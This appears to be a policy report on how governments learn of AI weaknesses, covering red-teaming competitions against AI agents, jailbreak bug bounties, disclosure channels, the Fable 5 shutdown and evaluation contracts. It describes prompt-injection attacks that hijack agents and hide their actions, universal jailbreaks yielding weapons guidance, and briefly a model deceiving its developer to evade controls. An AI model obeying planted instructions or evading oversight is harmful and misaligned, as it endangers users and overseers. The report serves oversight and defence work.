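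Comparisons between different competitions, or between a competition and a company's own tests, are weaker still. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how the tester samples, as well as on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published study that credited a new attack method with 89 percent success and an older one with 31 percent, but the new method had 392 chances at each question while the older one had a single chance. The two Gray Swan competitions likewise do not show that the worst models became more vulnerable between spring and winter, because the second had different tasks and required the agent to hide what it had done.

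The finding that got the most attention, that every model failed, is the least useful for telling models apart. Kaur points out that if a procedure succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its outcome is no evidence of which kind a model is. With thousands of attempts per model, at least one attack was almost certain to succeed against any 2025 model. Officials do learn from this result that no developer had solved the problem, which was worth establishing once.

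### Transfer and test sets

The organisers could also measure whether an attack on one model works on others. In the second competition, they took 2,679 successful attacks and ran each once against all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Almost none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of near-identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

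For governments, this may be the most important result of the two competitions. It suggests that a weakness in one company's model is often a weakness in its competitors' models too, so somebody has to warn all of them, and no single developer is well placed to do that. The exact percentages are less reliable, because forty-four attacks is a small sample. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make transfer look more common than it is. And many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model they had originally worked on.

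Successful attacks can be reused to test later models. Zou and colleagues built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from 4,700 of the spring competition's attacks, covering all 44 behaviours. They ran it against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, the models failed on between 20 and 60 percent of behaviours, and with ten, most models failed on nearly all of them. These rates are much higher than 3.4 percent because every attack in the set had already succeeded at least once. Officials can use them to estimate what an attacker with a good collection of attacks could do, but not how a newcomer would fare.

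The team keeps the benchmark private so that developers cannot train their models to pass it, but a fixed set of attacks still becomes easier for models to resist over time. Zou argued in his talk that such tests give a false sense of security because real attackers adapt to the defences they meet. The tests can also contain mistakes. According to *Gray Swan*, an unofficial online summary of the company's work, Anthropic used ART to test Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and the two companies found and corrected errors in the benchmark's grading.

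### Real attacks and real harm

Neither competition measures how often attacks succeed outside the competition. Participants in the second one could read the whole conversation in which their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A criminal who sends a malicious email to a stranger's assistant usually has neither advantage. The organisers also asked companies to turn off any extra filters around their models, and the organisers switched off extended reasoning on most models that had it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound.

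That holds only for the kind of attack they studied, in which the attacker gets one chance to plant a text and cannot respond to what the agent does next. They did not test longer attacks. A criminal group could also use automation, take more than three weeks and try to steal much more than $40,000.

Dziemian (2026) argues in the company's announcement, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, that even 0.5 percent is serious, since an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. The worry is reasonable, but the 0.5 percent is a share of deliberate attacks, many of them by experts, and almost none of the emails that an assistant reads are attacks. To estimate how many agents criminals will take over, an official would also have to know how many malicious inputs are in circulation and how good they are, which a competition cannot measure.

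It is even harder to infer real harm from a successful attack. The pharmacy and its patients were invented, and nobody lost any money. A success rate counts a chatbot that answers in the wrong language the same as one that hands over medical records. In a real company, a bank might block the payment or an employee might notice the missing files before any damage was done. The competitions provide even less evidence about the dangers that worry governments most. Testing whether an agent obeys a planted instruction may be informative about cybersecurity, but it has almost no bearing on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

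### What the institutes got, and what came next

After the spring competition, the sponsoring companies received the complete set of attacks. After the second, each company received only the attacks on its own models and on openly published ones, and only UK AISI and CAISI received everything. The two institutes can therefore run the complete test on any model they have access to and see weaknesses shared by several companies' models. The public received the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed against every closed model.

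CAISI helped design the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that CAISI will use the data to advise on future competitions and improve its own security measurements, and that comparisons like this one can help people choose a model for work with agents. UK AISI contributed authors to both papers and gained a list of skilled attackers to interview for jobs. These uses are all in testing and recruitment, and neither institute seems to have announced a decision about a particular model based on the results.

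The second competition has since become a series. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, again in partnership with the British and American institutes. The organisers use new scenarios and models in each round because fixed tests become outdated.

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge, its largest prize pool so far. This is probably the three-week November contest that Reflection was co-sponsoring, in which participants attack agents that run with the same control software real customers use. If so, its results should come closer to showing how well finished products resist attack. The 2025 contest could not show this because the filters were turned off.

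Singapore's regulator, IMDA, has tried a different measure, the time attackers need to succeed. *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) includes one comparison of how long participants took to get protected information out of an AI system in two languages. In English they needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques, while in Khmer the first simple question worked. One comparison proves little about Khmer in general. But time to success is easier to interpret than a success rate because it does not depend on how many failed attempts people happened to make, and an official can compare it with the hours an attacker is likely to spend.

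## How do bug bounties and independent researchers' reports reach officials?

UK AISI and CAISI received the full results of Gray Swan's second competition because they had helped run it. People who find weaknesses in AI models outside such competitions often have nobody to tell except the company that made them. Whether an official hears about the weakness then depends on what the company passes on and any contract the finder has signed.

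Some companies run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws they find in a product. Others run a disclosure programme, which accepts reports but does not pay for them. AI companies copied both from the software industry, but flaws in a model's safeguards are harder to define, reproduce and grade than flaws in code.

### What counts as a flaw?

A software bug is usually a mistake in the code. If a login page accepts the wrong password, nobody disputes that it is broken, and an engineer can find and correct the faulty line. When a chatbot gives advice about a pathogen, there is no faulty line to find, and whether it has failed depends on what its developer wanted it to refuse. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable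 effects.

Each company therefore decides what its own bounty covers. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, which covers attacks that hijack a user's AI agent, leaks of the company's secrets and ways of evading account bans. It excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI may pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a definite fix. A chatbot that uses rude language, or repeats something anyone could find with a search engine, does not qualify. OpenAI deals with jailbreaks about biological weapons, one of the dangers that most worry governments, in a separate private programme.

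Reproducing a flaw is also harder because models answer partly at random. OpenAI requires an attack that hijacks an agent through a third party's text to work at least 50 percent of the time, but its announcement doesn't specify the number of tries. An attack that works 40 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of meeting that threshold in ten tries. If the researcher and the company each make ten tries, they will reach opposite verdicts nearly half the time by chance alone.

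The company may also have changed the model between the two tests. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, the product someone used it through, and the user's location. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but not for the other details, so reporters have to add those themselves.

The most contentious question is how serious a reported flaw is. Software security has a common scoring system for vulnerabilities, but AI companies had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company that receives a report usually grades it, often against criteria that the researcher cannot see. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that this lets companies play down flaws, and that they have a motive to because they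 like to advertise how well their models resist attack. They want each company to publish its criteria in enough detail for a specialist to apply them. That seems reasonable for cyberattacks, but a very detailed list of which answers about biological weapons matter most could help an attacker.

### What have the bounties found?

Anthropic published unusually detailed results from a public test in February 2025. It protected a version of its model Claude with new classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous questions and answers, and challenged anyone to get it to answer eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. By the company's count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge in a week. Four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a wide range of forbidden questions. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

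In an earlier private bounty, 183 people had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused many harmless requests. The public test used a less restrictive system and had more attackers, and either difference could explain why the later version failed. Officials could read these results because Anthropic published them, but a company embarrassed by its results could have withheld them.

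OpenAI has been much more secretive about its biology bounties. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who could get answers to all ten biological and chemical safety questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000, but for five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

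The higher reward might mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or only that OpenAI wants more people to look for them. In its July announcement, OpenAI did not say whether anyone had won an earlier round or whether any government sees the results. It also did not mention governments when it announced the public Safety Bug Bounty, and its own teams assess the submissions.

OpenAI selects participants in its biology programme from applicants and people it invites, and they sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's bounty programme on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has a similar rule, which applies even to jailbreaks the company has fixed. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, these agreements prevent participants from telling governments or other developers what they have found unless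 the company consents.

The companies have a good reason for some secrecy, because a criminal could use a working jailbreak before they fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they point out that security researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for only a few months and could tell other affected companies privately in the meantime. They propose letting researchers notify governments at once and describe their work in general terms after a fix. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for companies and governments, so he has an interest in outside testers having more influence. But the proposal would add little security risk for the companies, since researchers still wouldn't publish prompts or dangerous answers.

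Anthropic has a less restrictive programme for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Since the summer of 2026, anyone can report a jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5 without signing an NDA. Researchers can tell other affected companies, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme does not pay them. Anthropic opened it after the US government had forced the model offline over a reported jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to that outside pressure, since biological weapons are no less dangerous than cyberattacks.

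### Reporting a weakness that several companies share

Many attacks in Gray Swan's second competition worked on several companies' models. Suppose that a researcher without an invitation finds one technique that gets dangerous advice about chemical weapons from five companies' models, and wants to warn all five. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the choices available in August 2026:

| Company | Where the researcher could report it | Limits |
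|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private bounty | Must be accepted and sign an NDA |
| Anthropic | Private bounty | Must be accepted and sign an NDA |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No way to describe the technique, and no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Its disclosure rules exclude jailbreaks |

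In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used the email address to report a universal jailbreak to xAI. He attached screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. He and Gleave suspect that companies avoid acknowledging such reports for fear of lawsuits, because a written record could later help someone prove negligence. That is possible, but the inbox may simply have been understaffed, and one unanswered email is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. Gleave knows people at several developers, but he says the developers still dispute how serious his findings are and decide for themselves when to act.

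Smaller companies are often no easier to reach. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18 percent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

A company that receives a report is unlikely to warn the others. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security agencies and incident databases, and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. OpenAI's form for security flaws has seven fields, while the one from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI, has 53. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to warn a dozen organisations could take a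 day or more.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have an agreement to share such information through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to disclose how much they use the agreement. Without that disclosure, an official who hears about a flaw from one developer cannot assume that the others know about it.

In their 2025 paper "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough", Longpre, Ruth Appel and others propose that researchers use a standard report, with the details a developer needs to repeat the failure and judge its urgency (Stanford HAI, *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, 2025). They also propose a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports to every affected company and keep a public record of known flaws and what developers had done about them.

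The software industry has had something similar since 1988. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University receives reports of software vulnerabilities, arranges fixes with all the affected companies and then publishes an advisory, so no company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

In July 2026, Longpre's group released FLARE-AI, a free tool that builds on these ideas. A researcher answers at least six questions, chooses the recipients and gets a report that computers can read and sort. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC's experts will review reports they receive through the tool and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign a flaw a public identification number, as they do for software. But Zhu and colleagues describe FLARE-AI as a demonstration that so far delivers reports to only a few organisations.

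FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for regulators such as the EU AI Office, though some of its recipients have their own ways of forwarding reports to the authorities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would notify governments and companies at the same time, grade every jailbreak on the same scale, and publish figures on how long each developer took to fix them. This would be much more useful to officials than separate inboxes, but the clearinghouse would also hold details of unfixed weaknesses that criminals and foreign intelligence agencies would like to steal. FLARE-AI reduces that danger by not keeping reports centrally, whereas the clearinghouse would have to keep some records to publish its figures.

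### Legal risk and safe harbours

Researchers who look for flaws in a model can lose access to it, because companies' terms of service usually forbid bypassing safeguards for any reason. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works, which cost him hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. The paper's evidence comes largely from its authors' and their colleagues' own experiences, so it doesn't show how common suspensions were.

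Researchers also risk being sued. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation, but it is unclear how this applies to someone who tricks a chatbot. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues give no example of a developer suing a safety researcher, but OpenAI accused *The New York Times* of hacking when the newspaper used evidence from tests of ChatGPT in a copyright case.

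These worries affect what officials learn. The 2024 paper reports that some researchers chose safer topics, shared sensitive results only with close contacts, or delayed disclosure. It also found that outside research was concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama, which people could download and attack without risking an account. An official who counted published flaws might therefore have mistaken the models that were easiest to study for the weakest ones.

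The 2024 paper "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that companies make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers would have to respect people's privacy, avoid damaging systems, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details secret for an agreed period, often 90 days. No company would have the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, a right that Anthropic and Meta reserved at the time. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its own safe harbour from security research to academic research on model safety, although the paper describes the new wording as somewhat ambiguous.

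The US government has declined to remove one of the legal risks. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions to section 1201 every three years, and in 2023 a petitioner requested one for research into bias in generative AI. In October 2024 the office recommended against it, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, did not grant it. The office recognised that such research was important, but concluded that account bans and terms of service were more serious obstacles than section 1201, and that an exemption would have left both in place. The office's conclusion may reassure researchers who only type prompts into a chatbot, but it does not protect them from being sued.

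Longpre and colleagues argue that criminals could not gain the protection of a safe harbour just by pretending to be researchers, because protection would depend on what they did, and they would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. Someone who used a jailbreak to commit a crime would lose the protection, and a company's promise not to sue would not prevent a prosecution anyway.

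That answer works well for most flaws but is weaker for biological and chemical weapons, where a court case after an attack would come too late. It is also a weaker argument for protecting researchers' accounts from suspension, because a company has to decide whether to block someone before it knows what they will do. The paper suggests that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance, or that companies could offer an independent appeal after a suspension. Vetting would exclude some capable people who have no institution behind them, as the biology bounties do. But a company can be strict about who tests for weapons advice and still let those testers tell a safety institute what they find. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend safe harbours only for people who follow established good practice, and want to avoid a "liability gap" in which nobody would be legally responsible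 for harm.

### Telling a government directly

A researcher who distrusts the companies might prefer to report directly to a government, but Britain has so far concentrated on improving the companies' own channels. In 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's cybersecurity agency, worked with UK AISI on guidance called *From bugs to bypasses*. It covers both paid bounties and unpaid disclosure programmes for ways round a model's safeguards, and draws on UK AISI's experience of judging the Gray Swan challenge, according to Professional Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the two agencies thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties could help much as disclosure programmes do for ordinary software. But the guidance is advice to developers, and a company can follow all of it without telling the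 government about any bypasses.

Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's 2025 law on frontier AI, developers and members of the public can report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES promises confidentiality to both groups on its reporting page, which is on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* site.

The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include thefts of a model's weights or losses of control that kill or injure someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A jailbreak that a researcher finds in a test and nobody has used to cause harm would not normally qualify. The law also did not cover a hack by an OpenAI agent in 2026, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, who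 wrote the law, called that a mistake.

The law also requires the office to review developers' reports but only allows it to review the public's, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. Outsiders cannot easily check what happens next, because the law exempts companies' and employees' reports from public records requests. The legislature and the governor will receive that information, possibly with parts removed (CalMatters, 2025).

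California does not seem to have published a count of the reports it received in 2026. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Because it does not have to review reports from the public, the summary may not show how many people sent them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published in November, includes how to sort incoming information about incidents among the choices California still has to make.

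In the EU, Article 90 of the AI Act allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. The panel can do so if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's stricter category for models with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. After informing a board of representatives from the member states, the Commission can then demand information or test the model.

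An Article 90 alert suits a jailbreak better than California's channel does, because the panel can send one before anyone is hurt. The panel's members can also judge technical evidence before it reaches officials. But a researcher who is not a member would presumably have to persuade the panel to act. Gleave is a member, yet he and Barton-Cooper do not mention alerts among the ways of reporting a jailbreak. Article 90 does not require the panel to publish its alerts, so it could have sent some even if none are public.

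The United States is setting up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities under an executive order of 2 June 2026. The clearinghouse would probably also sort reports of jailbreaks, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), though security experts doubted that the administration still had enough skilled staff to run it. Ten days after the president signed the order, the government restricted a model in response to a jailbreak report it had received by telephone.

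### The report that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected security organisations, but with stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found a way round those safeguards that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

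Amazon called administration officials about its report on Thursday evening, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had first reached Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon was testing the model on its own initiative, as Fortune (2026) relays an anonymous claim that the government had asked for the company's views.

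A source at Anthropic said that on Friday afternoon officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it. That evening, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended them for everyone.

Anthropic later tested how unusual the results were and found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read Amazon's report and said the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. Anthropic had shown her the report and consulted her, so she was not a neutral judge. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had spoken to technical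 staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed his open letter asking the government to reverse its decision.

Officials disagreed. One told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would make any gap in its safeguards more worrying. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access when it first heard about it. This argument has some merit, since officials had only hours to judge a new model already in public use. On the published evidence, though, the reported technique does not seem to have justified the order, because it exposed little that attackers could not get from older models.

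CAISI tested both the original safeguards and a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the technique. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks it more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both versions of the safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

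Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of the world's largest cloud companies, and its chief executive could reach a cabinet member by phone. Barton-Cooper, who had evidence of a jailbreak that produced guidance on a chemical weapon, got an automatic reply from xAI. Officials who depend on personal contacts will hear quickly from large companies, some of which compete with or invest in the developer they are reporting on, and may not hear from independent researchers at all.

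After the dispute, Anthropic drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 4 based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily criminals could discover it. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone else could find the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

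Anthropic says Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, so it would probably score zero too. That result is convenient for the company that led the drafting, although Amazon's involvement makes the scale somewhat more credible. Under the draft rules, a grader can raise the calculated score but not lower it.

Anthropic also promised to take part in the government's clearinghouse and to notify officials quickly of "significant" jailbreaks. This should give independent researchers who report through its new programme an indirect route to the US government, but Anthropic's staff will decide which findings are significant.

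## Whom do governments hire or authorise to test models?

An institute that waits for outsiders' reports learns only what they chose to look for and pass on. It can also choose a question and pay someone to answer it, or give a private organisation official standing to test models. Governments hire or authorise outsiders in six main ways.

| Arrangement | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A government pays a supplier for specified work | Deloitte's chemistry and biology questions for UK AISI |
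| Grant | A government funds research that the recipient largely designs | UK AISI's grants for research on AI's risks to society |
| Bounty for evaluations | A government pays anyone who builds a test that meets its criteria | UK AISI's bounty of 2024 |
| Authorisation | A government approves a private tester, and developers bring it their models | Scale AI in the United States |
| Research consortium | Organisations join a government body to work on methods and guidance | NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium |
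| Formal appointment | A government appoints experts under a law to test a model on its behalf | Article 92 of the EU AI Act |

### Scale AI and the American institute

In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale is a San Francisco company that mainly supplies training data for AI. In 2024 it won a one-year contract to work out how the Defense Department should test language models.

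Scale AI's research lab and the US institute were to develop tests together, and Scale would run them. Developers of any size could volunteer a model. The tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding. Developers would decide whether to share the results with the US institute and its counterparts abroad. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing facilities, which would be slow and expensive and probably not keep up with demand.

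Optional sharing was a serious weakness because developers could withhold bad results, so the institute would probably have seen a sample skewed towards good ones. The companies with the most capable models also had little need for Scale, because OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with the institute itself in August 2024. A high score in mathematics is also weak evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

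Authorisation also did not allow Scale to declare a model safe. Britain's AI Security Institute thought the science was too new for any independent evaluation to certify a model as safe.

The arrangement seems to have produced few public results. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), published fifteen months later, describes a continuing partnership in which Scale builds and runs the tests and officials interpret the results, but it names no model that Scale tested this way. Scale may have run tests that stayed private, as the agreement allowed. Scale also argues there that general benchmarks can show that a model is powerful but not whether it could help an adversary make a pathogen or attack a power grid. This criticism is fair, and it applies to the subjects Scale had announced in 2025.

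Scale also writes that the US government has no standing, independent capability to evaluate models. This overstates the gap, since the US institute had published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart in November 2024. Scale also has a commercial interest in the claim, because it sells model evaluations. But it probably wouldn't have made the claim if its own authorisation had solved the problem.

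The American institute has also bought tests. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that works on biological threats, reports that it won a contract from CAISI for evaluations of AI's biological risks, a subject that was not on Scale's original list.

### What Britain buys

Most of UK AISI's published contracts are for components of tests, such as questions, hacking exercises and human participants. The institute's staff can use these to test any model they have access to, so the supplier often does not need to see an unreleased model.

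At first the institute bought services without competition. In January 2024 it was two months old and had just begun recruiting for about 30 posts, according to PublicTechnology. Between then and March, its parent department, DSIT, awarded four contracts directly. It paid FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, £235,084 for biology evaluations under an eight-week contract (DSIT, 2024). It also hired Pattern Labs, an American security company, for cyber evaluations and work on safeguards, and raised the value of that contract from £195,434 to £293,151 within about two months.

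The other two went to Turing Innovations, the commercial arm of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, and to the American think tank Rethink Priorities. Turing Innovations received £160,750 for red-teaming with human experts, according to DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*. Rethink Priorities received £155,012 for a suite of evaluation tasks. DSIT wrote in *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024) that it held no competition because, for technical reasons, only Rethink Priorities could do the work. It gave the same reason for Turing Innovations.

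In December 2024 Rethink Priorities won a further £545,000 from DSIT to build "capture the flag" hacking exercises (DSIT, 2025). Whether or not it had rivals in February 2024, it had plenty by 2025, when 18 organisations bid to become the institute's partner for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities. Rethink Priorities' British arm won that contract too. The contract is worth £5 million, twice the initial estimate, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025).

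Far fewer organisations competed to supply tests in biology and chemistry. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes a £400,000 contract to build automated tests, which the consultancy Deloitte won in July 2024 against three other bidders. In February 2025 it beat two other bidders for a second contract, worth £950,000. Under DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), Deloitte writes questions and marking schemes, and finds experts to grade models' answers and to attempt the same questions for comparison. Deloitte expected to subcontract the laboratory studies, about 9 percent of the work.

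Some of the work the institute needed would have been impractical to do in-house. In August 2024 it hired Imperial College's consulting company for £210,281 to run a randomised trial on whether language models make synthetic biology accessible to non-experts. According to DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024), groups with varying levels of expertise would attempt a laboratory task with help from an internet search, a leading language model or a human expert.

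A year later, DSIT (2025) agreed to pay Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, £5 million to find and pay participants. DSIT planned about 20 studies of uplift, each with some 200 people working for around four hours, and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people, most with about 1,000 participants.

UK AISI wanted closer collaboration for work on safeguards. Pattern Labs won a second contract in September 2024, worth almost £460,000, to design new attacks on models and defences against those attacks. PublicTechnology reports that the company had to agree the detailed requirements with the institute's researchers and then meet one of them every week. DSIT also paid Faculty, a British AI company, £298,630 to map the defences of selected closed models and the ways an attacker might get past them (DSIT, 2024).

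These twelve contracts total about £13.7 million over some 20 months, and two of them account for £10 million. There are other contracts, but UK AISI has £66 million a year, so it seems to use contractors to extend its own team, which it calls the largest of its kind in any government.

### Paying for tests that the institute has not thought of

Contracts work best when a government can describe what it wants. In autumn 2024, UK AISI also opened a bounty for new evaluations of autonomous agents, such as tests of whether a model could copy itself across the internet. The bounty paid people for building good tests, rather than for finding flaws as a bug bounty does.

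Applicants first submitted a design, which a member of the AI Security Institute's technical staff reviewed. Those accepted received £2,000 for computing costs, built the evaluation with the institute's feedback, and had to deliver it by 15 March 2025. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, with more for exceptional work. It also offered to buy or license "scaffolds", the tools and control software that help an agent perform better in tests.

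The institute received more interest than it had expected and extended the first deadline by two weeks. The bounty let someone with one good idea contribute without bidding for a government contract. But the institute paid in full only if the finished evaluation met its criteria, so the builder bore most of the risk of failure.

The bounty was probably part of a larger fund. DSIT (2025) gave Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract to administer a fund for outside evaluations from October 2024 to March 2025. The bounty ran during nearly the same months, although the contract notice does not name it. According to the notice, the institute wanted to "massively increase" its number of evaluations. The full £2.3 million would have paid for about 150 evaluations at £15,000 each.

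UK AISI also offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on AI risks across society and in particular sectors, a field it calls systemic AI safety. A grant gives the institute less control over the result than a contract does. Most of this research would not produce a test that the institute could run on the next model, but it may still help officials decide which tests they need.

### The European Commission's contractors

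In 2025, the EU AI Office put much more of its technical work out to tender at once. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks. The sixth is for software and cloud support for testing AI agents.

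In each of the five risk areas, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm might happen and what level of capability should cause concern. They then build evaluations that only the Commission can use, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for assessing the risk. The office can also ask them for red-teaming or uplift studies, and they brief it regularly on new models and incidents.

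The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* values the tender at €9.08 million. The CBRN and sociotechnical contracts each last about three years. If the other contracts do too, the average is about €500,000 per lot per year, which is not much for original work on several kinds of weapon.

FAR.AI, the non-profit run by Adam Gleave, leads the CBRN group, with SecureBio and the French organisation SaferAI as partners. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) also lists GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp as subcontractors. FAR.AI will red-team for the manipulation lot too. For loss of control, the Commission hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, according to procurement records reported in The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026).

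The sociotechnical lot went to a group led by the consultancy Technopolis. The group also includes the Dutch research organisation TNO and the non-profit Algorithm Audit. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) says that Technopolis had already helped the office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The winners of the cyber and software lots do not seem to have publicised their contracts.

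### Experts with the law behind them

A contract with the AI Office does not by itself entitle FAR.AI or METR to test a company's unreleased model, but Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission a right of access to models. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check a company's compliance with the Act when the information the company has supplied is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint experts from the panel or elsewhere to do this, but they must have up-to-date technical expertise and be independent of any AI provider.

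An appointed expert could therefore examine a model even if its developer objected, which Scale AI and UK AISI's contractors cannot do. But the power to appoint experts is only a few months old, and the Commission does not seem to have announced an appointment yet. It may also have trouble finding people who qualify, since many of the best evaluators have worked with the companies whose models they would test. If the Commission interprets independence strictly, it could rule out some of its own contractors.

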